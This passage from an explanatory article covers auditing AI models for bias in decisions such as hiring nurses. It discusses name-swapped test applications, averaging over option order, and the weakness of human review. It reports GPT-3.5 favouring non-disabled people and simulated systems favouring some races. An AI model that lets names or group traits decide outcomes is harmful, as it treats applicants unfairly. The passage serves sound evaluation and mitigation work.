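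An equal split of 30 and 30 would still be troubling, because the name would have decided 60 cases. Some of those changes might be random variation, so the hospital should also run identical applications twice and count how often the answer changes. It should use its own job advertisements, since their wording can alter the result. It should also test every output it acts on, including salaries and refusals.

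#### Averaging over option order

When a prompt named two people, Azeem and colleagues averaged the probabilities over both orders. This cancels a preference for whoever comes first, but it doesn't remove a bias about the people themselves. GPT-3.5's preference for non-disabled people remained after averaging, with a gap of 98 percentage points for the heavy box and 67 for cooking dinner. Averaging is therefore mainly a way to measure that bias accurately. If the two averages are nearly equal, the software should have a fair way to break the tie, such as helping whoever arrived first. Otherwise, a trivial difference will make it favor the same kind of person every time.

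#### Human review

Many companies rely on a person to approve the model's choices. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system that favoured some races. Even when the system was moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

A reviewer who sees one application at a time also cannot notice a pattern across hundreds of them, and people have biases of their own. In an American field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), applications with White-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

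Review works better if people decide before they see the model's choice, and if they don't see the applicant's name. The hospital could also run the model twice on each application, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and send the case to a person whenever the answers differ. In the example above, a person would read 60 of the 1,000 applications. The other 940 would still need occasional checks, because a model can reject a good nurse under both names.
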